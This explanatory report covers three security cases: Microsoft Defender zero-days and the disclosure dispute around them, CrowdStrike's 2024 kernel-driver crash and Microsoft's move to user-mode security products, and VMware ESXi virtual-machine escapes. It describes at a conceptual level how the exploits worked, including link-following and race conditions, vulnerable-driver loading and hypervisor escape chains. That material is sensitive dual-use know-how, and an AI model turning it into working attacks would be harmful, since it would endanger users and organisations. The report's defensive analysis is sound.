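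RedSun was a flaw in Defender's clean-up routine. HotHardware's *Rejected By Microsoft, 3 Defender Zero-Days Are Now Actively Exploited* quotes the researcher's explanation. When Defender found a malicious file with a "cloud tag", it wrote the file back to its original location, and the exploit redirected that write to system files. The researcher thought this behaviour absurd, since an antivirus program is supposed to remove malicious files. Microsoft may have had a reason for it, but its advisory gives none. The advisory does confirm that RedSun was a link-following flaw and that Microsoft fixed it in the engine.

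The UnDefend flaw let an ordinary user block Defender's definition updates, so the product kept running but no longer received definitions for new malware. Microsoft rated it "Low", with a score of 4.0, because it gave the attacker no access to data and only partly disrupted one product. The rating seems too low because a disruption that would only inconvenience users of another program can, in a security product, make a different attack easier. The version of the platform that fixed BlueHammer was still vulnerable to UnDefend.

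Constantin (2026), in *The researcher Microsoft threatened just dropped a seventh Windows zero-day*, reported that the researcher published RoguePlanet in June, hours after Microsoft's monthly update with a record 200 fixes, and that it worked on fully patched machines. IlSoftware.it describes it as a race condition during quarantine, when Defender isolates a malicious file. The exploit tried to change what Defender was working on between a check and the operation that followed, and could make Defender overwrite a protected file. Microsoft acknowledged the flaw on 16 June and released a fix on 8 July, so machines with an up-to-date Defender engine are patched against RoguePlanet.

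iTnews' *Microsoft fixes 'RoguePlanet' Defender zero-day as researcher finds new holes* also reported two further problems that the researcher claimed to have found. One was a leak of eight bytes of memory. The researcher blamed it on extra hardening that Microsoft had shipped with the fix, but had found no way for an ordinary program to read the bytes. The other could fill the disk, because Defender limits the size of the files it will scan or quarantine but did not apply that limit when it stored the small label that Windows attaches to downloaded files. Microsoft had confirmed neither problem at the time.

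In August the researcher released ShieldBreak, which The Hacker News (2026) described as a bypass of the RoguePlanet patch. According to IlSoftware.it, it worked differently from RoguePlanet. Windows can call on an ordinary program to supply the contents of a file kept in cloud storage, and ShieldBreak used such a call to alter a file while Defender was scanning it. Attackers depend less on lucky timing when their own program supplies the file. Malwarebytes' *ShieldBreak bypasses Microsoft’s patch for earlier Defender flaw* (2026) concluded that blocking one way to achieve a result may leave others open. Microsoft fixed ShieldBreak on 3 September.

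Within a week, the researcher published ShieldCrash, a claimed bypass of that fix. Arghire (2026), in *New 'ShieldCrash' Zero-Day Exploit Targets Microsoft Defender*, reported that it grants full SYSTEM privileges. According to IT-Administrator's *Windows Defender*, however, the published code demonstrated only that an ordinary user could read any file with SYSTEM's rights, not write to one. The researcher said a fuller version was possible. In the days after the release, security companies were still checking the claimed bypass, and Microsoft had issued no specific remedy.

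In 2017, Microsoft took two days to fix the JavaScript flaw that Ormandy and Silvanovich had reported privately. It took 11 days to fix BlueHammer and about four weeks to fix RoguePlanet, although working exploits for both were already public. One probable reason for the difference is that a missing size check is in one place in the code, while a program that refers to files by name can make the link-following mistake wherever it touches a file.

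### What attackers did with the exploits

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. According to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, CISA added BlueHammer on 22 April and set a deadline of 6 May for action. It added RedSun and UnDefend on 20 May, according to the tracking pages *CVE-2026-41091* (2026) and CIRCL's *CVE-2026-45498* (2026). Attackers had used all three before Microsoft had a fix. HotHardware reports that the security company Huntress saw attackers using the exploits from 10 April, a week after the BlueHammer code came out and four days before the patch.

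A flaw can count as exploited even if the attack fails. In April, *Nightmare-Eclipse Tooling Moves From Public PoC to Real-World Intrusion* (Pham and Tigges, 2026) described an intrusion that Huntress had investigated. According to SaltData's summary, the intruder tried all three exploits on one victim, and all three failed. Defender quarantined the BlueHammer program, RedSun produced no result, and the intruder ran UnDefend incorrectly. Only a fourth tool, which opened a hidden connection out of the network, worked.

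Defender caught one of the attacks on itself, which is somewhat reassuring. But its alert named BlueHammer specifically, which suggests that Microsoft had written a detection for the published code. An attacker who rewrote the code might have got past it.

More worryingly, Paubox reports that CISA's catalogue now marks BlueHammer as used in ransomware campaigns, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment. This suggests that the exploit works at least some of the time, because ransomware groups usually abandon tools that never work. However, the entry doesn't include the number of victims or how often the exploit succeeded.

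Microsoft's advisories for RoguePlanet and ShieldBreak list no exploitation. That is weak evidence that nobody exploited these flaws, because the BlueHammer advisory also lists none, even though Microsoft revised it on 30 April, eight days after CISA added BlueHammer to its catalogue of exploited flaws. Microsoft did mark RedSun and UnDefend as exploited. CISA's catalogue is the better guide to these flaws, but it too can reflect only attacks that somebody noticed and reported.

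### The dispute over disclosure

Researchers usually report a flaw to the vendor privately and publish the details after a fix is out. Nightmare Eclipse published working code first, and timed at least the June and September releases to follow Microsoft's monthly updates. According to Cyderes, BlueHammer came with this message to Microsoft: "I was not bluffing Microsoft, and I'm doing it again."

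In posts quoted by HotHardware, the researcher alleged that people at Microsoft had threatened to ruin the researcher's life and then done so, that someone had broken an agreement, and that Microsoft sabotages researchers in general. The posts gave few details, and nobody appears to have confirmed the allegations independently. IT-Administrator describes the dispute as one over bug-bounty payments (rewards for reporting flaws) and Microsoft's handling of disclosure.

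Part of this may also have a mundane explanation. HotHardware relays a report that Microsoft may have set the BlueHammer submission aside because it lacked a video of the exploit. Will Dormann, an analyst at the security company Tharros, said the video requirement was one of the harder parts of reporting a flaw to Microsoft. If the missing video was the reason, Microsoft put off a serious flaw over a formality, but that would not amount to the personal campaign the researcher alleges.

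Microsoft said the researcher had failed to disclose the flaws responsibly and had put customers at risk. According to iTnews, Microsoft warned that its Digital Crimes Unit would keep pursuing cases against those involved, then backed down after a sharp backlash from the security industry. IT-Administrator reports that the warning concerned malicious activity that caused real harm to customers. Read narrowly, that covers only the criminals who used the exploits, but many in the industry took it to include the person who wrote them.

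Microsoft has a strong case that public disclosure harmed its customers. Attackers were trying out the BlueHammer code within a week of its release, on machines whose owners could do little about it. HotHardware's list of ways to avoid the flaws included turning Defender off or, for RedSun alone, turning off its cloud-delivered protection. Microsoft confirms that a machine with Defender disabled is not exploitable. But disabling it would leave most people worse off, because they would lose protection against all other malware in order to block an attack that requires an existing foothold on the machine. The researcher's best argument is that Microsoft's handling of reports drives people away from private disclosure, but even if that is true, it doesn't explain why users should suffer for it.

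### Why a sandbox does not help, and what would

In RedSun and RoguePlanet, the attacker did not need to take over the code that Microsoft's sandbox confines. The scanner could read the file without error and correctly identify it as malicious, and that detection triggered the privileged process. Moving code out of the kernel would not help with this error either, because a process running as SYSTEM in user mode already has all the authority over files that the attacker wants to use.

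One change that helps is for the privileged process to act on files through handles instead of names. If Defender opens a file once, checks what it has opened, and does everything else through the same handle, a user who later redirects the name can't change which file Defender acts on. To write a file back into a folder, Defender would need to hold a handle to the folder in the same way and refuse to follow any link on the path to it.

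A handle ties Defender to one file, but it does not necessarily stop another program from changing the file's contents, as ShieldBreak reportedly did during a scan. Defender could guard against this by locking the file, or by copying it to a protected folder and working only on the copy. Locking can interfere with programs that are using the file, and copying each file takes time and disk space.

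Defender could also give up its own authority during the write. A Windows service can temporarily take on a user's identity, which is called impersonation. If Defender wrote to a user's folder with only that user's rights, it could still follow a malicious link to a system file, but Windows would refuse the write because the user lacks permission. This directly addresses the confusion Hardy described, because the deputy specifies whose authority it is using. It also works when programmers have overlooked a way to redirect the name, as the history from RoguePlanet to ShieldCrash suggests they will.

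Defender cannot do all of its work with the user's rights. Malware that has gained administrator rights can protect its files so that only a more powerful account than the ordinary user's can delete them. A scheduled scan may also run when nobody is logged in, so Defender would have to decide whose rights to use. A reasonable compromise might be to use the user's rights to write anything into a user's folder, and to keep SYSTEM's rights for removing files through handles. A misdirected deletion can still break a computer, but it gives the attacker less control than a misdirected write.

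Microsoft has not published how it changed the engine after each of these flaws, so it is hard to judge whether the company is moving towards such a design or closing routes one at a time. Nightmare Eclipse claims that the September fix changed several places in the code and missed at least one, which, if true, suggests that Microsoft is closing them one at a time.

It isn't clear that any of this would have prevented BlueHammer. An update runs on behalf of the computer, not a particular user, so there is no user whose lower privileges Defender could use instead. The better protection for updates is to keep every file they rely on where ordinary users can neither read nor redirect it. This is easier for updates than for cleaning, because Defender controls where its updates are stored but has to clean malware wherever the attacker puts it.

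## CrowdStrike in 2024 and the move out of the Windows kernel

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a routine update to its Falcon endpoint agent, and the agent crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. No attacker was involved, whereas the Defender flaws of 2026 did harm only when exploited. The crash shows how much damage an error in a privileged agent can do to its host. It also led Microsoft to build an interface that lets security products work outside the kernel, which it released in November 2026.

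The figure of 8.5 million is Microsoft's estimate, published the next day. OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos* (2026) reports that this was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but that the economic and social effects were enormous because many companies that provide critical services used CrowdStrike.

### The missing twenty-first value

CrowdStrike updates Falcon in two ways. It releases new versions of the agent, which contain new code, and between versions it sends out "Rapid Response Content", files of patterns that describe how attackers behave. These files let Falcon recognize a new technique without new code. A part of the agent called the Content Interpreter compares the patterns with activity on the computer. On Windows, the comparison that failed took place inside a kernel driver.

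CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a feature the company added in February 2024. The feature looked for attacks that misuse named pipes and similar channels, which programs on the same computer use to exchange data. When a program created a pipe, the driver recorded facts about the event in a list of fields, and the interpreter compared each field with its pattern. A definitions file specified 21 fields, but the code that collected the facts supplied only 20.

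The mismatch did no harm for about five months because every pattern used a wildcard for the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the interpreter never had to read the value. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases also used a wildcard there. The company released the first patterns on 5 March, after a successful stress test, and three more updates in April. All of them worked as expected, according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024).

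The update of 19 July contained two new sets of patterns, and one of them had a specific pattern for the 21st field. On each computer that received it, the following then happened:

1. Windows notified the driver of an event involving a pipe.
2. The driver prepared a list of 20 pointers, each of which gave the location of a piece of text.
3. The interpreter asked for the 21st pointer. The code didn't check whether the list was that long, so it read whatever came next in memory.
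4. The code did check that this value wasn't zero, which would have meant an empty entry. It wasn't zero, so the driver treated it as an address and tried to read from it.
5. The address did not lead to valid memory. Because the mistake happened in the kernel, the whole computer crashed.

Programmers call this an out-of-bounds read. CrowdStrike's validation program, the Content Validator, was meant to catch faulty files before release. It compared the new patterns with the definitions file, found 21 fields in both, and approved the patterns. Neither the validator nor the tests compared the definitions file with what the agent's code supplied.

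CrowdStrike's full analysis shows that the agent was at fault as well as the July update. The agent's code had been supplying one value too few since February, and the July update was the first to need the missing value. The agent would not have crashed if it had checked the length of its own list. The executive summary makes it sound as if the update was just too long, because it says that the agent expected 20 fields and the update provided 21.

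The missing check resembles the one in Symantec's kernel unpacker, but CrowdStrike's flaw was less useful to an attacker. It allowed only a read, and the patterns came from CrowdStrike itself. The company concluded that an attacker could not exploit the flaw, and says a third-party review confirmed this.

### Why one file could stop millions of machines

CrowdStrike submits each new version of its Windows agent to Microsoft's driver certification program and tests it with the content files current at the time. Content it releases later reaches the same driver without new certification. CrowdStrike correctly stresses that this content is configuration data, not code, but that is less reassuring than it sounds because the data determined which entry in the list the driver would try to read. The driver had passed certification with files that never caused it to run the faulty code.

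CrowdStrike also did not release the update in stages. It listed the need for staged deployment among its findings and introduced it after the crash. It now tests new patterns on a small "canary" group of machines, then releases them to successively larger groups, waiting at each stage to see whether anything goes wrong, and can roll them back if problems appear. It also gave customers more control over when and where they receive this content.

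A hypothetical example suggests how much a staged rollout could have helped. Suppose CrowdStrike had sent the update to 0.1% of the 8.5 million machines, then to 1%, 10% and finally all of them, waiting an hour after each of the first three stages. The first stage would have crashed up to 8,500 machines. The number of Falcon agents that connect to CrowdStrike normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so if most of a group had stopped connecting within an hour, the company would almost certainly have noticed and could have halted the update before it reached the other 8.49 million machines.

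Staged rollout would delay each new set of patterns by three hours for most customers. This hardly matters for most threats, but a worm as fast as Witty would have finished spreading by then. A vendor may therefore want a faster route for emergencies, which is also when its staff are under the most pressure. Staged rollout also catches obvious failures better than quiet ones. A crash shows up at once, but if a new pattern fails to recognize an attack, the first group of machines will look healthy.

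A vendor that withdraws a bad update still has to repair the machines that already received it. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reported that the affected computers went into reboot loops. Falcon's driver loads early in startup, so a restarted computer would presumably load the same patterns and crash again, perhaps before it could download a correction. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that more than 97% of the company's Windows agents were back online on 24 July and about 99% on 29 July, when the remaining gap was no larger than normal weekly variation.

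CrowdStrike made small corrections to the code and took other measures, none of which required a new invention. On 25 July it added a check that stops the interpreter from reading past the end of the list, a standard precaution in any code that reads from a list. It also added a check on the number of fields when it builds the agent, which went into use on 27 July. It changed its tests to try a specific pattern in every field, and hired two outside companies to review the agent's code.

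### What needed to be in the kernel

CrowdStrike says it uses a kernel driver to see system activity, block actions in time, and start early. Sophos and Microsoft have given the same reasons for working in the kernel, and Microsoft also cites resistance to tampering.

These are good reasons to have some code in the kernel, but they don't explain why the comparison had to happen there. The driver has to notice the new pipe and may have to hold up the program that created it, but a user-mode process can check 21 pieces of text against a set of patterns. Sophos's main driver, for example, suspends some activity until a separate Sophos service returns a decision. The extra communication takes time, so the safer design would have made CrowdStrike's product somewhat slower.

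CrowdStrike wrote that it moves functions into user mode as Windows adds support for them, but that a robust security product would still need a kernel driver for at least some functions until significant further work was done. The company was defending its own design less than three weeks after that design had failed, so its claims deserve some scepticism. But Microsoft must have agreed that Windows lacked some of the necessary user-mode support, because it set out to build it.

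Kernel drivers carry another risk, which can last long after the vendor has fixed them. Windows requires kernel drivers to be digitally signed, and an old version with a known flaw may still have a valid signature. As the security company Elastic explains, attackers bring such a driver with them, load it, and use its flaw to gain kernel access. Ransomware groups now do this routinely to shut down endpoint agents before encrypting files. An old driver from a security vendor would be especially useful to them if it could already stop other processes. Microsoft maintains a list of vulnerable drivers to block, but the list can cover only drivers that somebody has already reported. According to Windows Central's *Windows 11 is getting a security checkup*, a new security baseline that Microsoft is testing also requires protection against vulnerable drivers.

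### Microsoft's response

In September 2024, Microsoft held a summit with security vendors on how to make Windows more reliable without weakening its protection. In November it announced the Windows Resiliency Initiative, which Microsoft's *Windows security and resiliency* (2024) describes as partly a response to the July crash. Microsoft promised to let vendors build security products outside the kernel, and it announced two other measures that would help whether an agent runs inside or outside the kernel.

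One change would require vendors in the Microsoft Virus Initiative, through which Microsoft works with makers of security software, to release all product updates in stages and monitor the results. This is probably the least burdensome protection against another outage like the one in July 2024, because it limits the damage from mistakes that nobody has anticipated. It depends on vendors applying the rule to data files as strictly as to new code, since CrowdStrike's update contained only data.

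The other was Quick Machine Recovery, which lets administrators send a targeted fix through Windows Update to computers that cannot start, without anyone visiting them. Microsoft later added point-in-time restore, which returns a computer to an earlier state, including its apps, settings and local files. Campus Technology's *Point-in-Time Restore Now Generally Available for Windows 11* (2026) reported its general release in July 2026. Because this restores everything, the user presumably loses any work saved only on that computer since the restore point.

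The new interface took longer. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) described a private preview in which selected vendors would try it. The partners included CrowdStrike, Bitdefender, ESET, SentinelOne, Trellix, Trend Micro and WithSecure, according to Redmond Channel Partner (2025). Microsoft made the Windows endpoint security platform generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026, a little over two years after the summit.

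### How the endpoint security platform works

With the platform, the security product runs in user mode and Microsoft's own code deals with the kernel. The product specifies what it wants to know about, Windows notifies it when a relevant event occurs, and the product can have the action blocked. Microsoft's *What's next* lists four areas that the first release covers:

- **Files.** A product could, for example, stop a program from writing malware to the disk.
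- **Processes.** It can see programs start and block a malicious one.
- **The registry.** This is the database of settings for Windows and its applications. Malware often changes it so that it will start again after a reboot.
- **The Object Manager.** This part of Windows keeps track of the handles through which programs use files, processes and other resources. A program needs a handle to another process before it can read that process's memory, so a security product can use these events to protect stored passwords.

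Network traffic isn't on this list, although two of Sophos's five drivers intercept it. A product that inspects traffic would have to keep a driver for that job or use another part of Windows.

The platform also has a recovery mechanism that lets Windows take steps to restore the system if a product or one of its protection rules causes a problem while Windows is starting. The mention of rules suggests that Windows can enforce some of a product's decisions during startup, which would partly replace the early start that vendors wanted from a driver.

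Microsoft published the following schedule with the release:

| Vendor | Product | Planned availability |
|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | Antivirus Free | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Sophos | Sophos Endpoint | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| CrowdStrike | Falcon | First quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | Defender | First quarter of 2027, in preview |
| ESET | Endpoint Protection | February 2027 |
| SentinelOne | Singularity | First half of 2027 |
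| Trellix | EDRF | First half of 2027 |
| TrendAI | Vision One | First half of 2027 |

A product can adopt the platform and still keep its kernel driver. CrowdStrike says it will use the platform to "augment the kernel-level protection" that Falcon already has. IlSoftware.it reads this as an addition to the driver, not a full replacement, and notes that Microsoft has not imposed a general ban on kernel drivers. Microsoft has also announced no deadline for all vendors to leave the kernel, according to OKdiario.

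The computer's trusted computing base shrinks only when a vendor removes code from its driver, not when it starts using the platform. The dates in the table therefore don't show when these products will become less dangerous to Windows. A better measure of progress would be how much kernel code each product still installs.

Security vendors have a reasonable motive for keeping a kernel driver. An attacker who loads a flawed but validly signed driver gets into the kernel and can then tamper with any user-mode agent. As long as Windows loads other companies' drivers, an agent that leaves the kernel becomes less able to resist such an attacker. The other way to close this gap is to reduce the number of kernel drivers generally. IlSoftware.it reports that Microsoft presented a Driver Quality Initiative in May 2026, which encourages hardware makers to write user-mode drivers or use standard ones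 supplied with Windows. Drivers that stay in the kernel are to have stricter controls on memory access.

The platform also makes every participating product more dependent on Microsoft. IlSoftware.it suggests that vendors may lose some independence, because detection increasingly passes through a central Windows component. If that component doesn't report a certain kind of event, no product that relies on it alone can react. A flaw in the component could also affect several vendors' products at once, and so reach more machines than a flaw in one vendor's driver does today. I still expect one shared component to be easier to examine thoroughly than eight separate drivers.

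The arrangement is commercially awkward too, because Microsoft's Defender competes with products from the vendors that depend on the platform. Defender is due to use the platform itself, which gives Microsoft a reason to make the platform work well. For now, a dissatisfied vendor can keep using its own driver. If Microsoft bans those drivers, it will matter a great deal whether the ban also applies to Defender.

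### Apple's and Linux's approaches

Apple's Endpoint Security framework for macOS resembles the new Windows platform. A security product runs in user mode, outside the kernel, and macOS notifies it of events such as a program starting or a file opening. For some events, macOS waits for the product to allow or refuse the action. Apple decides which developers may use the framework, and their products must still run as root, one of the most powerful accounts on the computer.

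Linux has a mechanism called eBPF that takes nearly the opposite approach. It lets a security product run small programs inside the kernel, but only after a part of the kernel called the verifier has examined them. The verifier analyses the paths a program could take and rejects it if it might read memory it shouldn't. For example, if a program reads from a list of 20 entries at a position taken from a data file, it must first check that the position is within the list. If it doesn't, the verifier will refuse to load it, whatever the data file contains.

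CrowdStrike's Windows driver lacked this check, so a verifier of this kind should have caught the mistake long before July 2024. The kernel would also have applied the check to every program, without relying on the vendor's tests. But the verifier is itself complicated kernel code, and a mistake in it could let a dangerous program through. It can confirm that a program reads only the memory it is allowed to read, but not that the program blocks the right things.

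### What a user-mode agent can still do wrong

If Falcon's interpreter had run in user mode in July 2024, the same out-of-bounds read would have crashed one process and left the rest of the computer running. For a hospital or an airport, that would have been far better. But a restarted agent would probably have crashed again at the next named pipe, which could have left millions of computers without protection at once. Their owners might have taken longer to notice, because a missing agent is much less obvious than a computer that won't start.

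An operating system that lets a security product block actions also needs a rule for when the product doesn't respond. If the system allows the action, an attacker can bypass the product by crashing it. If the system blocks the action, a crash can stop people from opening files or starting programs. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults favours blocking, but blocking every new process after a faulty update would come close to recreating the outage. A sensible compromise might be to always let a short list of essential Windows programs run, so that the computer can at least download a fix.

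The agent also keeps its SYSTEM rights after it leaves the kernel, and the attacks on Defender's clean-up routine needed only those rights. They include the right to load drivers, so an attacker who takes over the agent may be able to get into the kernel that way. Moving the agent makes accidental crashes much less harmful, but it protects less against deliberate attacks unless the vendor also reduces the agent's rights.

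Even an agent with no programming errors can do widespread damage if its instructions are wrong. Suppose a vendor sends out a malware pattern that also matches a company's payroll program. The agent, working as designed, blocks the program on all of the company's machines. Windows keeps running and no process crashes, so the recovery mechanism has nothing to repair. IlSoftware.it similarly points out that a security process outside the kernel can still hang, slow the computer down or apply the wrong rules. The vendor's best protection against a wrong rule is to try it on a few machines first and be able to withdraw it quickly, and it could have done both while its agent was still in the kernel.

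## VMware ESXi: escaping a virtual machine through its virtual devices

An endpoint agent in a virtual machine depends on the hypervisor, the layer beneath its operating system, whether or not the agent runs in the kernel. ESXi is VMware's hypervisor for company servers. On 4 March 2025 Broadcom, which owns VMware, disclosed three ESXi flaws that attackers had apparently already exploited. Together, the flaws let someone who controlled one virtual machine take over the host and, through it, every other virtual machine running there.

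### Why a virtual device is a parser

A driver operates a device by writing numbers to the device's addresses. When the hypervisor emulates the device, the processor pauses the guest at each write and hands control to the hypervisor. The hypervisor stores the numbers until they form a complete command, then carries it out. For a disk controller, this usually means reading or writing the host file that serves as the guest's disk.

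An administrator of the guest can replace the driver with a program that sends any numbers in any order. Code on the host then has to interpret them, much as an antivirus engine has to interpret a hostile file. The hypervisor's job is harder in one respect, because a file is usually complete before a scanner opens it, while a driver and its device exchange a series of messages. The hypervisor must keep track of partly sent commands, and the guest receives each reply before it sends the next message. The two often exchange larger blocks of data through shared memory, which the guest can alter while the hypervisor is reading it.

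Researchers at the security company Synacktiv broke out of Workstation, VMware's hypervisor for desktop computers, at a hacking contest in 2025. They started with the emulated devices, a well-known attack surface that includes graphics accelerators, network adapters and drives, and found a usable flaw "fairly quickly".

Some virtual devices have no physical counterpart. VMware's Virtual Machine Communication Interface (VMCI) is a fast channel between a guest and its host. The Host-Guest File System (HGFS) lets a user drag a file from the desktop into a virtual machine's window. Each needs its own parser on the host, and two of the three flaws of March 2025 were in VMCI and HGFS.

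### VENOM and the virtual floppy drive

Geffner (2015), in *VENOM*, announced a flaw in the virtual floppy drive that many virtualization platforms still provided, although few guests had any use for one. The code came from QEMU, an open-source emulator, and SC Media's *‘VENOM’ vulnerability enables virtual machine escapes* lists the hypervisors Xen and KVM among the platforms that used it. The flaw had existed for about eleven years, since QEMU's developers added the floppy controller in 2004, according to Infosec Institute's *VENOM Vulnerability Opens Millions of Virtual Machines to Attack*.

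CrowdStrike's *VENOM Vulnerability Details*, written by the discoverer, explains the mistake. The emulated controller stored incoming bytes in a 512-byte buffer and used a counter to track where the next byte should go. Each command's routine was supposed to reset the counter to zero after the command finished. If it didn't, further bytes would continue along the buffer and eventually past its end.

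The controller reset the counter immediately for 30 of its 32 commands. For one of the other two, the routine reset it only after 20 milliseconds, and the guest could keep sending bytes in the meantime. The routine for the other could skip the reset altogether. Its error check should have caught this case, but it tested for a length above 7, and the length for that command was always 6.

The buffer was safe only if 32 separate routines all did the same housekeeping correctly. A check in the one routine that stored the bytes would have protected the buffer from a mistake in any of them, or in any command added later.

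Geffner described a possible attack from a guest rather than one he had observed. CrowdStrike worked with the main vendors so that fixes were ready by the day of the announcement. Some users also had further protection. Ubuntu's *VENOM* (2015) points out that Ubuntu's usual management software ran each QEMU process under a separate account with limited rights and confined it with AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts what a program can reach. An attacker who broke out of the guest would have been inside that restricted process.

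Removing an unneeded device is safer still, but few devices are as dispensable as a floppy drive. In March 2024 Broadcom disclosed other flaws that let a guest's administrator reach the hypervisor. VMware's *VMSA-2024-0006* suggested removing the virtual USB controllers as a workaround, but warned that this might not be feasible at scale and might interfere with access to a virtual machine's console.

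### The three flaws of March 2025

ESXi runs a separate process, called VMX, for each virtual machine. VMX handles devices where speed is not critical, along with features such as clipboard sharing, according to *The Great VM Escape*, the security company Huntress' account of an intrusion it investigated. Because VMX processes whatever the guest sends, VMware put it in a sandbox. An attacker in a guest therefore has to take over VMX and then escape the sandbox. Broadcom's *VMSA-2025-0004* (2025) describes a flaw for each of these steps, and a third flaw that makes the first step easier.

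The third flaw was an information leak (CVE-2025-22226, severity 7.1 out of 10). The HGFS code read past the end of a piece of memory, as CrowdStrike's driver did in 2024, but here the guest could obtain the data. Such a leak defeats ASLR's random addresses because the parts of a program lie at fixed distances from each other, so an attacker who learns one part's address can calculate the rest.

CVE-2025-22224 (severity 9.3) let the attacker run code as the VMX process. Broadcom classifies it as a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw in VMCI that led to a write outside the intended memory. The Defender flaws of 2026 included races of this kind over files, but in a hypervisor the attacker usually changes a number in shared memory. For example, a guest might announce a 100-byte message. The hypervisor checks that the message fits in its 200-byte buffer, the guest changes the number to 5,000, and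 the hypervisor reads the number again and copies 5,000 bytes. The hypervisor can prevent this by copying the number into private memory once, then checking and using only that copy. Broadcom's advisory doesn't identify the value that VMCI checked, so the actual mistake may have been somewhat different.

The last flaw, CVE-2025-22225 (severity 8.2), let an attacker who controlled VMX escape the sandbox by triggering a write to an arbitrary location in the hypervisor's kernel. A sandboxed process has few rights, but it still has to make requests to the kernel, which must treat each one as potentially hostile, like the supervisor program Saltzer and Schroeder described.

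All three steps start from a guest in which the attacker is already an administrator. Rapid7 (2025), another security company, stressed that nobody could exploit the flaws remotely without such access. If a company runs its own servers, an attacker must first break into at least one virtual machine and gain high privilege there. On a host that a provider rents out, a customer can skip this step because each customer is the administrator of their own guest. Broadcom seems to have had rented hosts in mind, since its severity calculation for CVE-2025-22224 lists the privileges required as "none".

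Broadcom credited Microsoft's threat intelligence team with reporting the flaws. It offered patches but no workaround. It wrote that it had information suggesting attackers had used all three flaws, but it did not describe the attacks.

### The intrusion that Huntress investigated

Huntress published the first detailed account of such an attack after seeing an intruder deploy an ESXi escape toolkit in December 2025, nine months after the patches. Huntress has high confidence that the intruder entered through a SonicWall VPN, a security product that gives staff remote access to the company's network. The intruder then used a stolen Domain Admin account, which had administrator rights throughout the Windows network, to reach the backup domain controller, one of the servers that check Windows passwords, and then the primary one. The intruder deployed the toolkit on the primary domain controller,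 which was a virtual machine.

About 20 minutes later, the intruder changed the firewall to block the server's internet access but not its access to the internal network, which can stop security tools from contacting their vendor. The intruder then began collecting files to steal. Huntress thinks the attack could have ended in ransomware, and The Hacker News' *China-Linked Hackers Exploit VMware ESXi Zero-Days to Escape Virtual Machines* (2026) reports that Huntress stopped the intruder before the final stage. It is less clear how far the escape got. Huntress concludes that the attacker gained full control of the hypervisor, while SecurityWeek's *Exploit for VMware Zero-Day Flaws Likely Built a Year Before Public Disclosure* (2026) describes only an attempt to exploit the flaws.

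The toolkit needed kernel access inside the guest before it could attack the host, because it had to communicate directly with the virtual VMCI hardware. Its own driver had no valid signature, so it first loaded a legitimately signed driver with a known flaw. Ransomware groups use the same method to shut down endpoint agents.

The toolkit supported 155 builds of ESXi, from version 5.1 to version 8.0, and stored 17 memory positions for each. It failed on any other build. A folder name in Chinese translates as "All version escape - delivery", but the instructions were in English, so Huntress suggests that the developers may have meant to sell the toolkit. If they did, the intruder of December 2025 may have had no part in writing it. Huntress infers from the Chinese text and the quality of the work that the developer was well resourced and probably based in a Chinese-speaking region, but it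 does not name an organization.

Compilers often record in the finished program where the developer's files were stored. Here the folder names included the dates 2 November 2023, for a tool that communicates with a compromised host, and 19 February 2024, for the driver that performs the escape. The second date is good but not conclusive evidence that somebody was working on the exploit more than a year before Broadcom's disclosure. The developer could have given the folder any name, and may have kept changing the driver long after creating the folder. The earlier date is weaker evidence because the communication tool contains no exploit and works with any version of ESXi.

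Huntress has only moderate confidence that the toolkit exploits the three flaws of March 2025. The toolkit leaks memory through HGFS, corrupts memory through VMCI and then escapes to the kernel, which matches Broadcom's descriptions of the flaws. But those descriptions are only a few sentences long, and Huntress says it couldn't confirm the exact cause of the leak. SecurityWeek reports the match as fact. If the match is wrong, hosts with Broadcom's patches may still be vulnerable to the toolkit.

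### Ransomware and unpatched hosts

On 4 February 2026, CISA marked CVE-2025-22225 in its KEV catalogue as used in ransomware campaigns. Help Net Security's *CISA confirms exploitation of VMware ESXi flaw by ransomware attackers* (2026) noted that the catalogue still listed ransomware use of the other two flaws as "Unknown", despite public reports of ransomware attacks using all three. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's alert *Multiple Vulnerabilities in VMware Products* relays such reports.

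CISA's marking can't fully describe the ransomware attacks. An attacker can use CVE-2025-22225 only from inside the VMX process, so the ransomware groups must have taken over VMX first, possibly through CVE-2025-22224 or a different flaw. Help Net Security also pointed out that CISA often updates the ransomware field late, so "Unknown" is little reason to delay a patch.

Many owners delayed patching. SecurityWeek cites data from the Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for vulnerable systems, showing that more than 30,000 exposed ESXi hosts were possibly still vulnerable to CVE-2025-22224 on 8 January 2026, ten months after the fix. The count excludes hosts that are not reachable from the internet, which an intruder already inside a company could attack just as well. Some owners had no patch to install because versions 6.x and earlier were past the end of support.

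Patching a hypervisor can also be more disruptive than updating an antivirus engine. Microsoft's 2017 fix for Defender reached most machines automatically within two days. Mynavi News' *VMware製品に新たな脆弱性23件、深刻度は最大9.8 認証回避や任意のコード実行の恐れ* (2026) reports that the ESXi fixes of November 2026 require restarting the host. Administrators must first move the host's virtual machines elsewhere or shut them down.

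### What control of the host gives an attacker

A guest's memory is part of the host's memory, and its disks are usually files on the host's storage. An attacker with full control of the host can read passwords from a guest's memory, copy or encrypt its disks, or shut down the guest along with its endpoint agent. The hypervisor belongs to the trusted computing base of every guest it runs, so even a flawless agent is as exposed to this attacker as a bad one. Confidential computing is an attempt to change this by having the processor encrypt a guest's memory so that the host cannot read it.

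A security agent inside a guest can't raise an alarm about this attack because it learns about file activity from the guest's operating system. When an attacker on the host encrypts the file that holds the guest's disk, that operating system isn't involved, so the agent receives no report. The attacker can also copy a domain controller's disk, which holds the company's password data, without logging in to the domain controller.

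This helps explain why an intruder who already had a Domain Admin account would bother to escape a virtual machine. The account gave control of the company's Windows computers. Controlling the host could also give the intruder access to any virtual machines outside the Windows domain and a way to encrypt every guest at once, from a system that probably wasn't running the company's security agents.

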